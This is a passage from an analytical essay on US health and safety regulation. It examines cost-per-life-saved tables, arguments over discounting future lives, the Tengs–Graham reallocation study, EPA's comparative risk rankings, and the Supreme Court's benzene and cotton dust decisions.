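Donohue (1999), in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, accepted much of Heinzerling's criticism of Morrall but rejected her discount rate of zero. Morrall had classed about 22 of the 44 rules as too expensive. Heinzerling's objections to his risk estimates, and to counting rules that agencies had dropped, reduced the number to 11. It fell further, to two, only because of the zero rate. Donohue thought a rate of 10 percent was too high, but wanted a lower positive rate or a range of rates. He argued that Heinzerling had exaggerated the rules' merits about as much as Morrall may have exaggerated their faults.

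Morrall had defended discounting lives as well as money. If an analyst discounts only money, he pointed out, a rule that saves 100 lives ten years from now looks better than an equally expensive rule that saves 99 lives today.

Another argument for discounting lives at the same rate as costs is that an agency would otherwise always do better to wait. Suppose a programme saves one life per $1 million in any year, and invested money earns 5 percent a year after inflation. An agency with $10 million can save ten lives now, or wait a year and save 10.5. If the later lives count in full, waiting is better, and the same is true every year, so the agency never acts. OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, a chapter of the 2003 federal budget, gives this as its reason for using the same rate. The argument assumes that somebody will invest the money and later spend it on saving lives,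 but a smelter that avoids the cost of an arsenic rule has no reason to do so.

Discounting has its own absurd results over very long periods. In a law review article, Viscusi quotes an example by Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman in which a billion deaths in 500 years, discounted at 5 percent, count for less than one death today. Even at 3 percent, they count for only about 380. But this example involves people who do not yet exist, while for workers in an arsenic smelter, who are already alive, the question is how much it is worth today to avoid a cancer decades from now.

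Heinzerling (2001) later made a more direct case about such workers in *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law*, arguing that a rule starts to benefit people as soon as it lowers their risk, rather than in the year when they would have fallen ill. By the time a doctor can detect a cancer, it is too late to prevent it, so the moment that matters to a regulator is when the disease begins. People exposed to a slow poison also suffer before any illness appears. She cites interviews with people living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who feared after its accident that radiation had got into their bodies, homes and gardens.

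Her argument is a good reason not to treat a life saved as something that arrives after 37 years, but it does not show that preventing a distant death is worth as much as preventing an immediate one. The wage studies behind the VSL mostly concern jobs that kill people suddenly, often in middle age. A worker might pay less to avoid a cancer at 75, because it would take fewer years of life, or more, because of the dread and the illness. Only evidence about what people want can settle that, and there is no reason to expect the answer to match a 10 percent discount rate. It seems most reasonable to use a low positive rate and show the undiscounted number of lives beside the result.

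### Parker's critique and the later tables

Morrall replied to his critics in 2003 and extended his list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001. He wrote that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He again found that the cost per life saved varied widely, and he found that cancer rules cost more per life saved than rules on accidents or heart disease.

Richard Parker, a University of Connecticut law professor who had earlier worked at EPA, made a broader attack in the same period. His *Grading the Government* examined three "regulatory scorecards": Morrall's table, a study co-authored by John Graham, and a dataset by Robert Hahn, who claimed that more than half of the major rules issued since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. Parker complained that all three relied on data nobody could check, used biased samples, presented forecasts as if they were measurements,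 and ignored unquantified benefits. In an article for the Center for American Progress, he added that Morrall had still not named the studies behind his revised estimates.

The same article reports that Hahn's spreadsheet listed zero benefit for 41 of 136 major rules. One of these rules protected 3.9 million farm workers from pesticide poisoning, and another required plans for cleaning up large oil spills. Hahn had described his figures as the government's own numbers, but he had assigned the zeros himself.

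Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, also objected that most scorecards can identify rules that are too strict but not rules that are too lenient or missing. This objection applies less to Morrall, who concluded in 1986 that the government should consider more safety regulation and suggested several cheap new rules in 2003.

OMB's budget chapter met some of Parker's objections because OMB published its calculations. The chapter covered ten rules from 1995 to 2000, which OMB admitted were not a random sample. These are the chapter's results, in 2001 dollars.

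| Rule | Type | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forklift drivers | Safety | Below zero |
| Emissions from oil refineries | Health | Below zero |
| Head protection in cars | Safety | $0.67–0.71 million |
| Reflective markings on heavy trucks | Safety | $0.92 million |
| Child car seats | Safety | $1.5–4.9 million |
| Treatment of surface water | Health | Below zero to $6.8 million |
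| Protection of railway track workers | Safety | $7 million |
| Nitrogen oxides from power stations and industry | Health | $3.7–8.3 million |
| Methylene chloride in workplaces | Health | $12.7 million |
| By-products of water disinfection | Health | Below zero to infinite |

A negative cost means that the rule's other benefits, such as fewer injuries, are worth more than the rule costs. The range for disinfection by-products is wide because scientists did not know whether these chemicals cause bladder cancer, and if they don't, the rule saves no lives. OMB remarked that the older tables, which gave one number for each rule, did not show such uncertainty.

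Discounting matters here too, though less than in 1986. OSHA expected its limit on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, to save 34 lives a year. OMB assumed that the cancers would take 20 years to appear and discounted at 7 percent, which reduced the figure to 8.8. Without discounting, the cost per life falls from $12.7 million to about $3.3 million.

Because the calculations are public, readers can also find mistakes in them. For the railway rule, OMB valued 32.6 deaths at $2.7 million each and gave the total as $62 million, but 32.6 times $2.7 million is $88 million. The rule costs about $8 million or $10 million per life, depending on which number is wrong, instead of $7 million.

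*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) seems to be the most recent rule-by-rule comparison, and it includes nine EPA rules on air pollution. Its main purpose is to estimate the cost per life saved above which a rule can be expected to raise the overall death rate, because paying for the rule leaves people with less money to spend on their own health. It puts that cost at about $99 million.

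OMB's yearly reports now compare total benefits with total costs instead. OMB's *2015 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2015) put the yearly benefits of major rules from the previous ten years at $261 billion to $981 billion, and their costs at $68 billion to $103 billion. Most of the rules had positive net benefits, and the few that didn't were usually required by law. These totals cover only rules for which agencies estimated both benefits and costs in dollars. In fiscal year 2014, agencies issued 19 major rules that did more than transfer income, and gave both estimates for 13 of them.

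Quantitative estimates are much less common for ordinary rules. McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020), in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, call it a myth that most regulations have them at all. Cecot and Hahn (2020) find that most agencies that do put costs or benefits into dollars don't make their data and models readily available online. Parker's complaint about figures that nobody can check therefore applies to the agencies as well as to their critics.

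### How much of the spread survives?

The 720,000-fold range in Morrall's table depends almost entirely on the formaldehyde rule and a few others that would prevent hardly any deaths. Heinzerling's own figures still differ by up to fiftyfold, from about $100,000 to nearly $5 million per life for 42 of the 44 rules. In OMB's table, the rules with a single positive estimate or a narrow range run from about $0.7 million to $12.7 million, an 18-fold difference.

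The gap between safety and cancer rules shrinks too. If the cancers would have appeared after 20 years, Morrall's 10 percent rate multiplied the cost per life by 6.7. Removing it brings the median cancer rule down from $37.6 million to $5.6 million, which is 11 times the safety median instead of 75 times. With the 37-year delay of the arsenic case, it is only about twice the safety median. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the gap is between sevenfold and twentyfold. (Counting life-years would widen it again, since OMB's typical cancer victim loses 21.5 years of life and its typical accident victim 39.)

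Errors in the estimates could explain some of the remaining difference. Morrall put EPA's asbestos ban at $104 million per life, while a study described in Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) put it at $49 million. *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Carlin 2005) mentions a later check on OSHA's cotton dust rule, which found that the forecasts of both costs and benefits had been wrong by a factor of about ten. A tenfold difference between two individual rules may therefore mean little. Such errors are less likely to explain the whole difference between car safety and workplace cancer rules, unless most of them went in the same direction.

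The most useful evidence of tunnel vision in Morrall's table is two pairs of entries, each pair covering a single hazard. OSHA's first asbestos rule, in 1972, saved an estimated 396 lives a year at $7.4 million each. By 1986 the annual risk to each exposed worker had fallen from 39 in 100,000 to 6.7 in 100,000, and a second rule saved about 75 lives a year at $89.3 million each. Both rules prevent the same diseases, with similar delays, so the discount rate has little effect on the twelvefold rise in cost per life saved. It does have a large effect on whether the second rule was worth its cost.

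The other pair concerns acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres. OSHA's 1978 limit saved 6.9 lives a year at $37.6 million each. The table also lists a rejected option from the same year, apparently a stricter limit, that would have saved 0.6 lives a year at $308 million each. OSHA thus declined to require the kind of expensive final increment that Breyer described.

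## Could the same money save 60,000 more lives a year?

In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham, drawing on research at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money from expensive ways of saving lives to cheap ones. Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder", and critics of regulation quoted the number for years. But most of the additional lives saved would have come from medicine and accident prevention, and only a small part of the gain involved pollution rules.

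### Comparing 587 measures

Graham and Vaupel (1981) had already compared 57 life-saving programmes and found large differences in cost per life saved, and even larger ones in cost per life-year. For the new research, Tengs directed a team of 20 that collected published economic analyses of anything that lowers the risk of early death in the United States, from vaccinations to asbestos bans. They found estimates for 587 measures.

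*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) revises published estimates to fit common definitions of costs and benefits where possible, because the original analyses defined them differently. It counts costs regardless of who pays them and discounts future years of life at 5 percent. The median measure costs $42,000 per life-year. The median is $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control, which covers limits on substances such as benzene, asbestos and radiation. As with Morrall's table, discounting makes cancer prevention look more expensive, and so does counting life-years rather than lives.

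The most expensive measure in the study, a chloroform standard for 48 pulp mills, would have cost $99 billion per life-year. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) reprints this and ten other options for pulp and paper mills from the study. A chloroform standard for seven mills would have cost $25,000 per life-year, and another for 17 mills would have cost nothing or saved money. The government never proposed any of the eleven, so, like the rejected rules in Morrall's table, they don't show that anyone wasted money.

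### Moving the money

The second study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), covered only the 185 of the 587 measures for which national totals for costs and life-years were available. To estimate how widely each measure was already in use, Tengs and Graham asked experts what share of the people it was meant for were receiving it in 1992. They then multiplied its full cost and full benefit by that share.

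Tengs later gave the totals in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The best plan for the same money would have funded every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per life-year and none that cost more. It would have saved 1.23 million life-years, a gain of about 638,000, or 10.6 discounted years for each of the 60,200 extra lives.

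Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before and spend $31.1 billion less. The savings can exceed the entire $21.4 billion only because some neglected measures save more money than they cost. The cheapest plan would leave the country $9.7 billion a year better off.

Three of the measures in Tengs's report show how the reallocation works. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

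| Measure | Cost per life-year | Spending now | Life-years now | Spending after | Life-years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle-cell screening and treatment for black newborns | $236 | $0.18 million | 769 | $0.23 million | 961 |
| Heart transplants | $158,000 | $253 million | 1,600 | $255.8 million | 1,617 |
| Limits on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | $2.8 million | 0.5 | $0 | 0 |

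Dropping the limits on phosphorus plants frees $2.8 million. The first $45,000 pays to screen the 20 percent of black newborns who are not currently screened, which adds 192 life-years. The remaining $2.75 million pays for more heart transplants, which add 17. Screening provides more than 90 percent of the gain for less than 2 percent of the money. Taking the $45,000 from the transplant budget instead would have lost only about a third of a life-year, so most of the gain doesn't depend on dropping the phosphorus limits.

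Tengs's report also has an example with ten measures, in which the best use of $210 million raises the total saved from 7,645 life-years to 9,325. About 1,300 of the 1,680 extra life-years come from advising pregnant smokers to quit if their doctors don't already do so, which is the case for one in five. This advice saves more in medical care than it costs in doctors' time.

### Money that nobody was spending

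Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. EPA had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79, and a court had overturned its bans on 21 asbestos products. If nobody was spending money on those 79 measures, there was none to move elsewhere.

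Tengs had told the Senate in 2001 that the study assumed no use for only 20 of the 185 measures. It must therefore have treated at least 59 of the 79 as partly or fully in use. Tengs said that, according to the experts, a measure might be used to some extent even without a rule. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that firms would voluntarily spend millions of dollars per life-year on benefits that go mostly to other people.

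She also found that some measures appeared on the list more than once. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times, and arsenic controls at glass plants appeared twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. If the calculation treated these duplicates as separate measures, some of its "savings" could come from choosing the lower estimate for the same measure. Of the 90 measures, 81 fell under legal provisions that Congress had since rewritten or EPA had stopped using, so they were a poor guide to current regulation.

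Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, defended including measures that no agency had required and again relied on the experts' judgement that firms had adopted some of them. Tengs added that nobody could know whether the sample was representative. Tengs also argued that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so leaving such benefits out did not necessarily put environmental rules at a disadvantage.

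Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, agreed that such a study may include unused measures but objected to reallocating money that nobody was spending on them. She had asked Tengs and Graham what rate of use they had assumed for the 79 measures, and neither had told her. Graham by then headed the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' rules for the White House, and she noted that he was warning agencies against this kind of irreproducible data.

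Graham answered in a footnote to his 2008 article, *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, that a reallocation study needs some measures already in use, to supply the money, and some that are not, to spend it on. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the study counted money from rules that never took effect.

Heinzerling seems to be right about the mistake, but it probably had only a modest effect on the 60,200. According to Tengs's NCPA report, all 139 government regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion a year, less than a fifth of the total. Suppose that none of this money existed. The study's two main results imply that the $31.1 billion between the cheapest plan and the best one buys about 638,000 life-years, or one for every $49,000. Because the best plan funds the cheapest measures first, its last $4.11 billion must buy fewer than this average, which means 84,000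 life-years at most. Removing that money would reduce the gain by no more than about 13 percent. (The true limit could be somewhat higher, because the $4.11 billion is a net figure and some safety rules save money.)

### "Statistical murder"

In 1996 Graham told Koman, of *Harvard Magazine*, that spending money on what frightens people instead of what kills them could amount to "a form of statistical murder". Heinzerling traces the phrase to Graham's written testimony to Congress the year before. According to the House Committee on Science's *Risk Assessment and Cost Benefit Analysis* (1995), the hearing concerned a bill to require cost-benefit analysis of health, safety and environmental rules.

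Graham told senators that reallocating the same money could save 60,000 more lives a year (*Testimony of John D. Graham, Ph.D*, 1999). He presented this as evidence that "a smarter regulatory system" could protect people better at less cost. Parker later summarised his claim as saying that 60,000 people die each year because of irrational regulation.

The breakdown in Tengs's doctoral thesis, which Heinzerling consulted, gives little support to the regulatory reading. More than half of the gain came from medicine and only about 5 percent from toxin control, which leaves roughly two-fifths for injury prevention. Reallocating money within EPA produced less than 2 percent of the gain, or fewer than about 1,200 lives a year. Tengs also rejected it, telling the Senate, "We did not conduct an analysis of the output of the regulatory system."

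Yet the report for the NCPA contains such an analysis, and it supports Graham better than the number he quoted. Using only the 139 regulations, Tengs found that the same $4.11 billion could save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. The extra 117,000 life-years are 18 percent of the overall gain, or around 11,000 lives a year at the study's average number of life-years per life saved. Since reallocation within EPA adds so little, most of this gain must come from other agencies' rules, on hazards such as traffic and dangerous products, or from moving EPA's money to those agencies. But EPA's measures make up nearly two-thirds of the 139, so the imaginary spending matters much more here, and 11,000 is probably too high.

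The medical gains are uncertain for a different reason, because Tengs and Graham assumed that covering the last people would cost no more per life-year than covering the first. A pregnant smoker whom nobody has advised to stop may rarely see a doctor, and finding her costs money. Heinzerling suspected that the study had assumed some measures could spread further than was practical. If so, the estimate of 60,200 lives is too high because the last people are expensive to reach, just as the last part of a risk is expensive to remove.

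Even if the estimate of 60,000 lives were much lower, the study would still be good evidence that the country was neglecting cheap ways to save lives. It is much weaker evidence of overregulation, and it has little bearing on tunnel vision in Breyer's sense because it mostly compares whole measures with each other.

### Would the savings reach another hazard?

Cancelling a wasteful rule does not by itself save anyone. If a phosphorus plant no longer has to control its emissions, its owner keeps the $2.8 million and has no obligation to pay for sickle-cell screening. Graham quotes several legal scholars who make this objection, including Robert Verchick, who remarked that chemical companies' heavy spending on Superfund cleanups is hardly the reason insurers underfund flu vaccines.

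Graham accepted that this might be true under existing law, and proposed changing it to allow "risk trading". A company could ask its regulator to approve an alternative plan that would save more lives than complying with the rule. The regulator would monitor the results, and the company would receive limited legal immunity. He thought Superfund cleanups were a good candidate because of the costs Hamilton and Viscusi had found at most sites.

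Congress allowed a small version of this in 1996, when it let states accept some radon in drinking water in return for larger reductions in cancer risk from radon in indoor air. Radon was a sensible choice because Heinzerling found that reducing it in homes was the only large unused opportunity among the study's toxin controls. In 2008, Graham complained that EPA had been slow to carry out the scheme.

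Risk trading can also take protection away from one group to benefit another. Jonathan Bender, whose work Graham discusses, would allow a trade only if the money went from one specific place to another and everyone the original rule protected did at least as well afterwards. Graham thought the second condition would lose much of the benefit. He wanted trades to produce a gain for society as a whole, and for the poor in particular. Families beside a waste site could keep their cleanup under Bender's condition, but might lose it under Graham's if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

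Heinzerling asked why, if money can be moved so freely, it should come first from programmes that save lives. The study did not consider taking money from subsidies for mining, farming or tobacco, or from military spending. Tengs defended the narrower scope as more sensible scientifically. The narrower scope makes the calculation easier, but it excludes many budgets that could be cut with little or no loss of life.

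Savings could also reduce other risks without any formal transfer, because people with more money spend some of it on their own health. Viscusi's *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* calculates the cost that leads to one additional death by dividing the VSL by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. A VSL of $5 million and a share of 10 cents, for example, give $50 million. Viscusi's range is $30 million to $70 million. At those values, returning the full $4.11 billion to the public would prevent about 60 to 140 deaths a year, compared with 11,000 from an ideal reallocation among regulations. Nearly all of the promised gain therefore depends on someone deliberately directing the money to the regulations that would save the most lives.

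The neglected measures are much easier to act on because they don't require repealing any rules. A state could spend $45,000 on sickle-cell screening, and advice to pregnant smokers would pay for itself.

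## Do agencies work on the largest risks?

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and specialists spent nine months comparing the hazards their agency might tackle. In their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), they concluded that EPA was working hard on waste sites, whose risks they judged medium or low, and doing little about larger risks such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Advocates of requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental rules later used the report to argue their case. Because it compares whole hazards, the report is evidence about what Breyer called "random agenda selection" more than about tunnel vision.

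### Thirty-one problems, four rankings

The staff defined 31 environmental problems, mostly along the lines of EPA's existing programmes. Four groups ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and "welfare", which covered harms such as haze and damage to materials. They ranked the residual risk under the controls then in force, and did not combine the four lists. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, reports that no problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. For example, global warming ranked high for ecology and welfare but low for health, while radon ranked high for health but low for ecology and welfare.

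Morgenstern, who headed EPA's policy analysis office, also compared the rankings with the agency's effort and with national polls. These are some of the results.

| Problem | Residual risk | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low (polled as "radiation") |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
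| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental chemical releases | High | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

EPA's effort matched public opinion better than it matched the risk rankings, so its agenda may not have been "random". Accidental releases were an exception, because the public worried about them but EPA did little about them.

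The mismatch with risk is also smaller than it looks. Other agencies are mainly responsible for workers' exposure and consumer products, so low effort at EPA does not mean that the government ignored them. EPA's own budget is a poor measure of what the country spends, because a hazard that occupies few EPA staff can still cost industry billions. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), from Congress's audit office, attributes only about 8 percent of national pollution control costs in 1987 to EPA and 63 percent to the private sector.

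### The Science Advisory Board's review

William Reilly, who became head of EPA in 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to review the rankings. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board endorsed the general approach and urged EPA to aim its efforts at the best opportunities for reducing risk, but it doubted many of the rankings. The list of problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people, which made comparisons unreliable, and it left out the loss of habitat and genetic diversity.

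The board's health panel thought the data too limited to rank risks accurately, so it named only the four problems with the strongest evidence of high risk: outdoor air pollution, indoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, and pollutants in drinking water. The ecology panel put habitat destruction, extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in its top group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in its lowest. The board added that some risks are so serious and so slow to reverse that it is worth acting early, as insurance, even on incomplete evidence.

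### What changed in budgets and laws

According to EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the publication of *Reducing Risk* to start a national debate on whether Congress and EPA should set priorities by comparing risks. The effect on EPA's budget is hard to establish. Gutenson, an EPA analyst, reports in *Comparative Risk* that higher-risk problems received 18 percent of the agency's proposed budget for 1993 and about 30 percent for 1994. These figures show proposed rather than actual spending, and Gutenson does not attribute the large increase to the risk rankings. A former boss of Gutenson's used to say that everyone at EPA budgeted by looking back at last year's figures and adjusting them.

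Meanwhile, existing laws were shifting spending in the opposite direction. According to GAO's report, EPA expected the yearly costs of Superfund and related programmes to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000. Konisky (2001) writes in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* that the 1987 report did not immediately lead EPA to reallocate its resources.

EPA also sponsored similar projects in states, tribes and localities, and by 1997, 39 were finished or under way. The best-known result is Washington State's 1991 clean air law, passed after the state's project gave air pollution a high ranking. Hawaii set up its first indoor air programme and began testing children for lead, and Ohio's governor put $500,000 into environmental education. Other projects struggled. In Maine, a subcommittee spent six months designing a ranking procedure that the participants overhauled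 within three hours of starting to use it. California carried out one of the most extensive technical analyses but had not produced a ranking by 1997.

Jones, in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, drew on seven years' experience of comparative risk projects. Even in Washington State and Seattle, where officials adjusted their priorities, Jones found no shift of resources from a low risk to a high one. Washington's air law added protection against a high-ranked hazard without taking money from a low-ranked one. Most projects planned a second phase to compare the cost and feasibility of solutions but usually abandoned it. Jones thought the projects did more good by getting officials, scientists and citizens to talk to each other than by moving resources.

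*Comparative Risk and the States*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, describes another practical use. When Washington's Department of Ecology had to save money, it used what it had learned from its project to choose the least harmful cuts instead of trimming every programme equally. This is perhaps the closest any of the projects came to what Breyer wanted.

Some states now use risk assessments to plan their budgets. Pew's *Assessments of Emerging Risks Can Ease Budget Pressures* (2026) describes quarterly forecasts in Oregon that consider how artificial intelligence, population change and natural hazards will affect the economy and tax revenue. These forecasts don't rank hazards by the harm they do to people.

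### Can anyone rank such different risks?

Critics objected that the rankings rested on judgement and poor data. The 1987 staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds or even thousands of others. They did not know whether the 30 were the worst or only the best studied, so they had to guess at the total risk. Better data would have been expensive. In the 1980s EPA spent more than $1 million each on local projects that did their own monitoring, and Gutenson reports that even these were often not scientifically credible enough to support decisions about single pollutants.

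The usual reply is that the differences between hazards are large enough to detect even with bad data. Konisky combined 39 health rankings from national, regional, state and local projects. Indoor air pollution came first and outdoor air pollution second, while hazardous waste tied for ninth among 13 categories. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 12 of the 39 rankings came from EPA's headquarters and regional offices, and other projects borrowed their evidence. Vermont's project, for example, relied heavily on existing data for indoor air, as Minard (1991) explains in *A Focus on Risk*. It still seems safe to conclude that indoor air was a greater danger to most Americans than waste sites were, though a difference of two or three places in the combined ranking may mean nothing.

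Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck observed in *Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that most risk-ranking exercises had given little attention to their methods, and began a project at Carnegie Mellon University to develop better ones.

Better methods would not help much if the categories stayed so broad. "Indoor air pollution" includes both radon and tobacco smoke, and Konisky points out that an official can't tell from a high rank for the whole category which part to deal with first. An official who cut a whole programme because of its low rank could also lose some cheap protection. Waste sites ranked medium or low as a group, yet the best Superfund cleanups may have averted cancers for only about $150,000 each.

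### Experts and the public

Experts mostly rank health risks by expected deaths and illnesses. Other people also care whether those at risk consented, how frightening the danger is and whether the burden is fair. EPA staff deliberately left these considerations out of their 1987 ranking. Yet such concerns may justify spending more to prevent a death from buried waste than one from radon, for which nobody is to blame. The agency's Science Advisory Board accepted part of this argument, writing that public perceptions of risk reflect values such as justice, which the government has a duty to protect, and that science alone should not determine policy.

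Vermont's project gives some idea of how much of the disagreement comes from values and how much from lack of information. In an informal survey, Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. A committee of 20 citizens then spent a year studying the evidence. It judged the problems partly by their effect on quality of life, including fairness and peace of mind, and not just by the experts' criteria. Yet it ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water in the middle.

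This suggests that many people underrate radon because they know little about it. But the committee was not a random sample, and state employees prepared most of its evidence. The public may also have been right about water, which the Science Advisory Board had just listed among its four high health risks, although Vermont's water may be cleaner than the national average. Jones also warns that people who only read the results of such a project may not change their minds as the participants do.

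Values explain more of the concern about waste. Vermont's analysts concluded that landfills did less damage to health or nature than to the look of the landscape, fairness and peace of mind. A count of deaths would have left out most of that harm. But the argument from consent does not justify neglecting radon, since a family that does not know about the gas in its basement has not agreed to breathe it.

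### Why the largest risk may not come first

Even a perfect ranking by size would not tell an agency where to spend its next dollar. That depends on how much risk the dollar removes. If a hazard kills R people a year, and the next measure against it prevents a share f of those deaths at a yearly cost of c, then

lives saved per dollar = R × f / c.

A ranking by size gives only R. Here are two hazards with invented figures.

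| | Large hazard | Small hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 5,000 | 50 |
| Yearly cost of the next measure | $100 million | $10 million |
| Share of deaths it prevents | 0.2 percent | 40 percent |
| Lives saved per year | 10 | 20 |
| Cost per life saved | $10 million | $500,000 |

The small hazard should come first, although it kills only a hundredth as many people. Once the agency has paid for that measure, the small hazard still kills 30 people a year. If those deaths are expensive to prevent, the next dollar should go to the large hazard. The right order can change with every step, so a fixed list of priorities soon goes out of date. In 1988, GAO advised EPA to concentrate on problems that "pose the greatest risk and are most amenable to remedy". An agency that insisted on both conditions would pass over the small hazard, which offers the best value in the table.

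Morgenstern admitted that the 1987 study had not examined how hard the 31 problems would be to control. It left this out partly because a ranking that did not directly affect budgets was less threatening to the managers taking part. Morgenstern nevertheless thought EPA should move resources towards large risks it had neglected. The first measures against a hazard are usually the cheapest, and if the hazard is large, even research or public information may save many lives for little money. This is plausible at least for radon in homes, where Heinzerling later found a large unused opportunity.

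The rankings give much less support for cutting programmes that address low-ranked risks. Treatment plants clean nearly all American sewage before it reaches rivers, so the residual risk is small, but it would grow quickly if the plants closed. Morgenstern thought waste sites were different, because their risks seemed low even without large past spending on them. But to decide how much to cut, EPA would have needed to estimate how each reduction in its waste programmes would affect people's health, which the 1987 study did not cover.

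## Why do agencies pursue small remaining risks?

Breyer thought agencies pursue small remaining risks because public alarm, detailed laws and cautious science reinforce one another. Alarm about a hazard, such as a leaking waste dump, leads Congress to pass a law that tells an agency what to do and often stops it from weighing the cost. Nobody can measure very small risks directly, so the agency's scientists fill the gaps with cautious assumptions. News reports of the resulting high estimates alarm people further. If the agency later revises its estimate or misses a deadline, people trust it less, and Congress gives it stricter instructions.

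Research on how people judge risk supports the part of the explanation about alarm. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) reviews studies in which people overestimate small risks, such as botulism, and underestimate large ones, such as heart disease. People will also pay more to eliminate a risk than for an equal reduction that leaves some of it in place. When experts disagree, people tend to believe something close to the higher estimate, whether it comes from the government or from industry, so a reassuring second opinion does little to calm them.

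### Laws that leave out cost

Some American laws let an agency stop when further protection costs too much, and others do not.

| Law | What it asks for | Can the agency weigh costs against benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act (1972) | Protection from "unreasonable risk" | Yes |
| Offshore drilling law (1978) | The safest technology that is economically feasible | Yes, if the extra benefit clearly does not justify the extra cost |
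| Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970), on toxic substances | Protection of workers' health "to the extent feasible" | No |
| Clean Air Act (1970), on national air quality standards | Protection of public health with a margin of safety | No |
| Delaney clause (1958), on food additives | No additive that causes cancer, in any amount | No |

The drilling law comes closest to a safeguard against tunnel vision, because it calls for comparing a measure's extra cost with its extra benefit. The Delaney clause is at the other extreme, because under it the size of the risk makes no difference. *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) reports that about a fifth of registered pesticides were suspected carcinogens, and in 1996 Congress passed a new pesticide law largely to deal with the problems the clause was causing.

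OSHA regulates both accidents and toxic substances, and its record suggests that the law matters. In Viscusi's 1996 list, OSHA's final rules on accidents cost between $300,000 and $5.3 million per life saved, while those on individual toxic substances cost at least $17.1 million. Discounting accounts for part of the gap, and toxic substances may be harder to control. But the same agency issued both sets of rules, so a general lack of interest in cost can't explain the difference.

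### Benzene, cotton dust and clean air

In 1978 OSHA cut its limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise. It therefore chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet, without estimating how many cancers this would prevent. The rule would have required about $266 million of new equipment and $34 million a year in running costs, and would have reduced exposure for 35,000 workers. The initial cost was $1,390 per worker in rubber factories and $82,000 per worker in refineries that produced benzene. An industry witness calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years. By that estimate, the running costs alone were about $100 million per death prevented.

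The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. The lead opinion held that OSHA must first show that existing exposures pose a "significant risk", because a safe workplace need not be risk-free. Under this opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The opinion left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits.

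In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to weigh costs against benefits when it set limits on toxic substances. The case concerned cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung, a disease that can leave workers struggling to breathe. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the health benefits of its new dust limits justified their $656.5 million cost. The Court disagreed because the law required OSHA to protect workers as far as "feasible", which it read as "capable of being done". Congress had therefore already put workers' health ahead of every consideration except whether industry could achieve the limits.

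The companies had also argued, much as Breyer does, that strict rules on one substance could divert money from reducing other workplace hazards. The Court answered in a footnote that the argument concerned how OSHA chose between hazards, not how strict each limit should be. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a mill that spends heavily on controlling dust may have less to spend on guarding its machines.

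Together, the two decisions mean that OSHA can't tighten the limit on a toxic substance unless it shows that the substance poses a significant risk. Once it has shown this, it must tighten the limit as far as is feasible, even when the last increment brings little benefit for its cost. This is why OSHA could not use the incremental costs it calculated for chromium.

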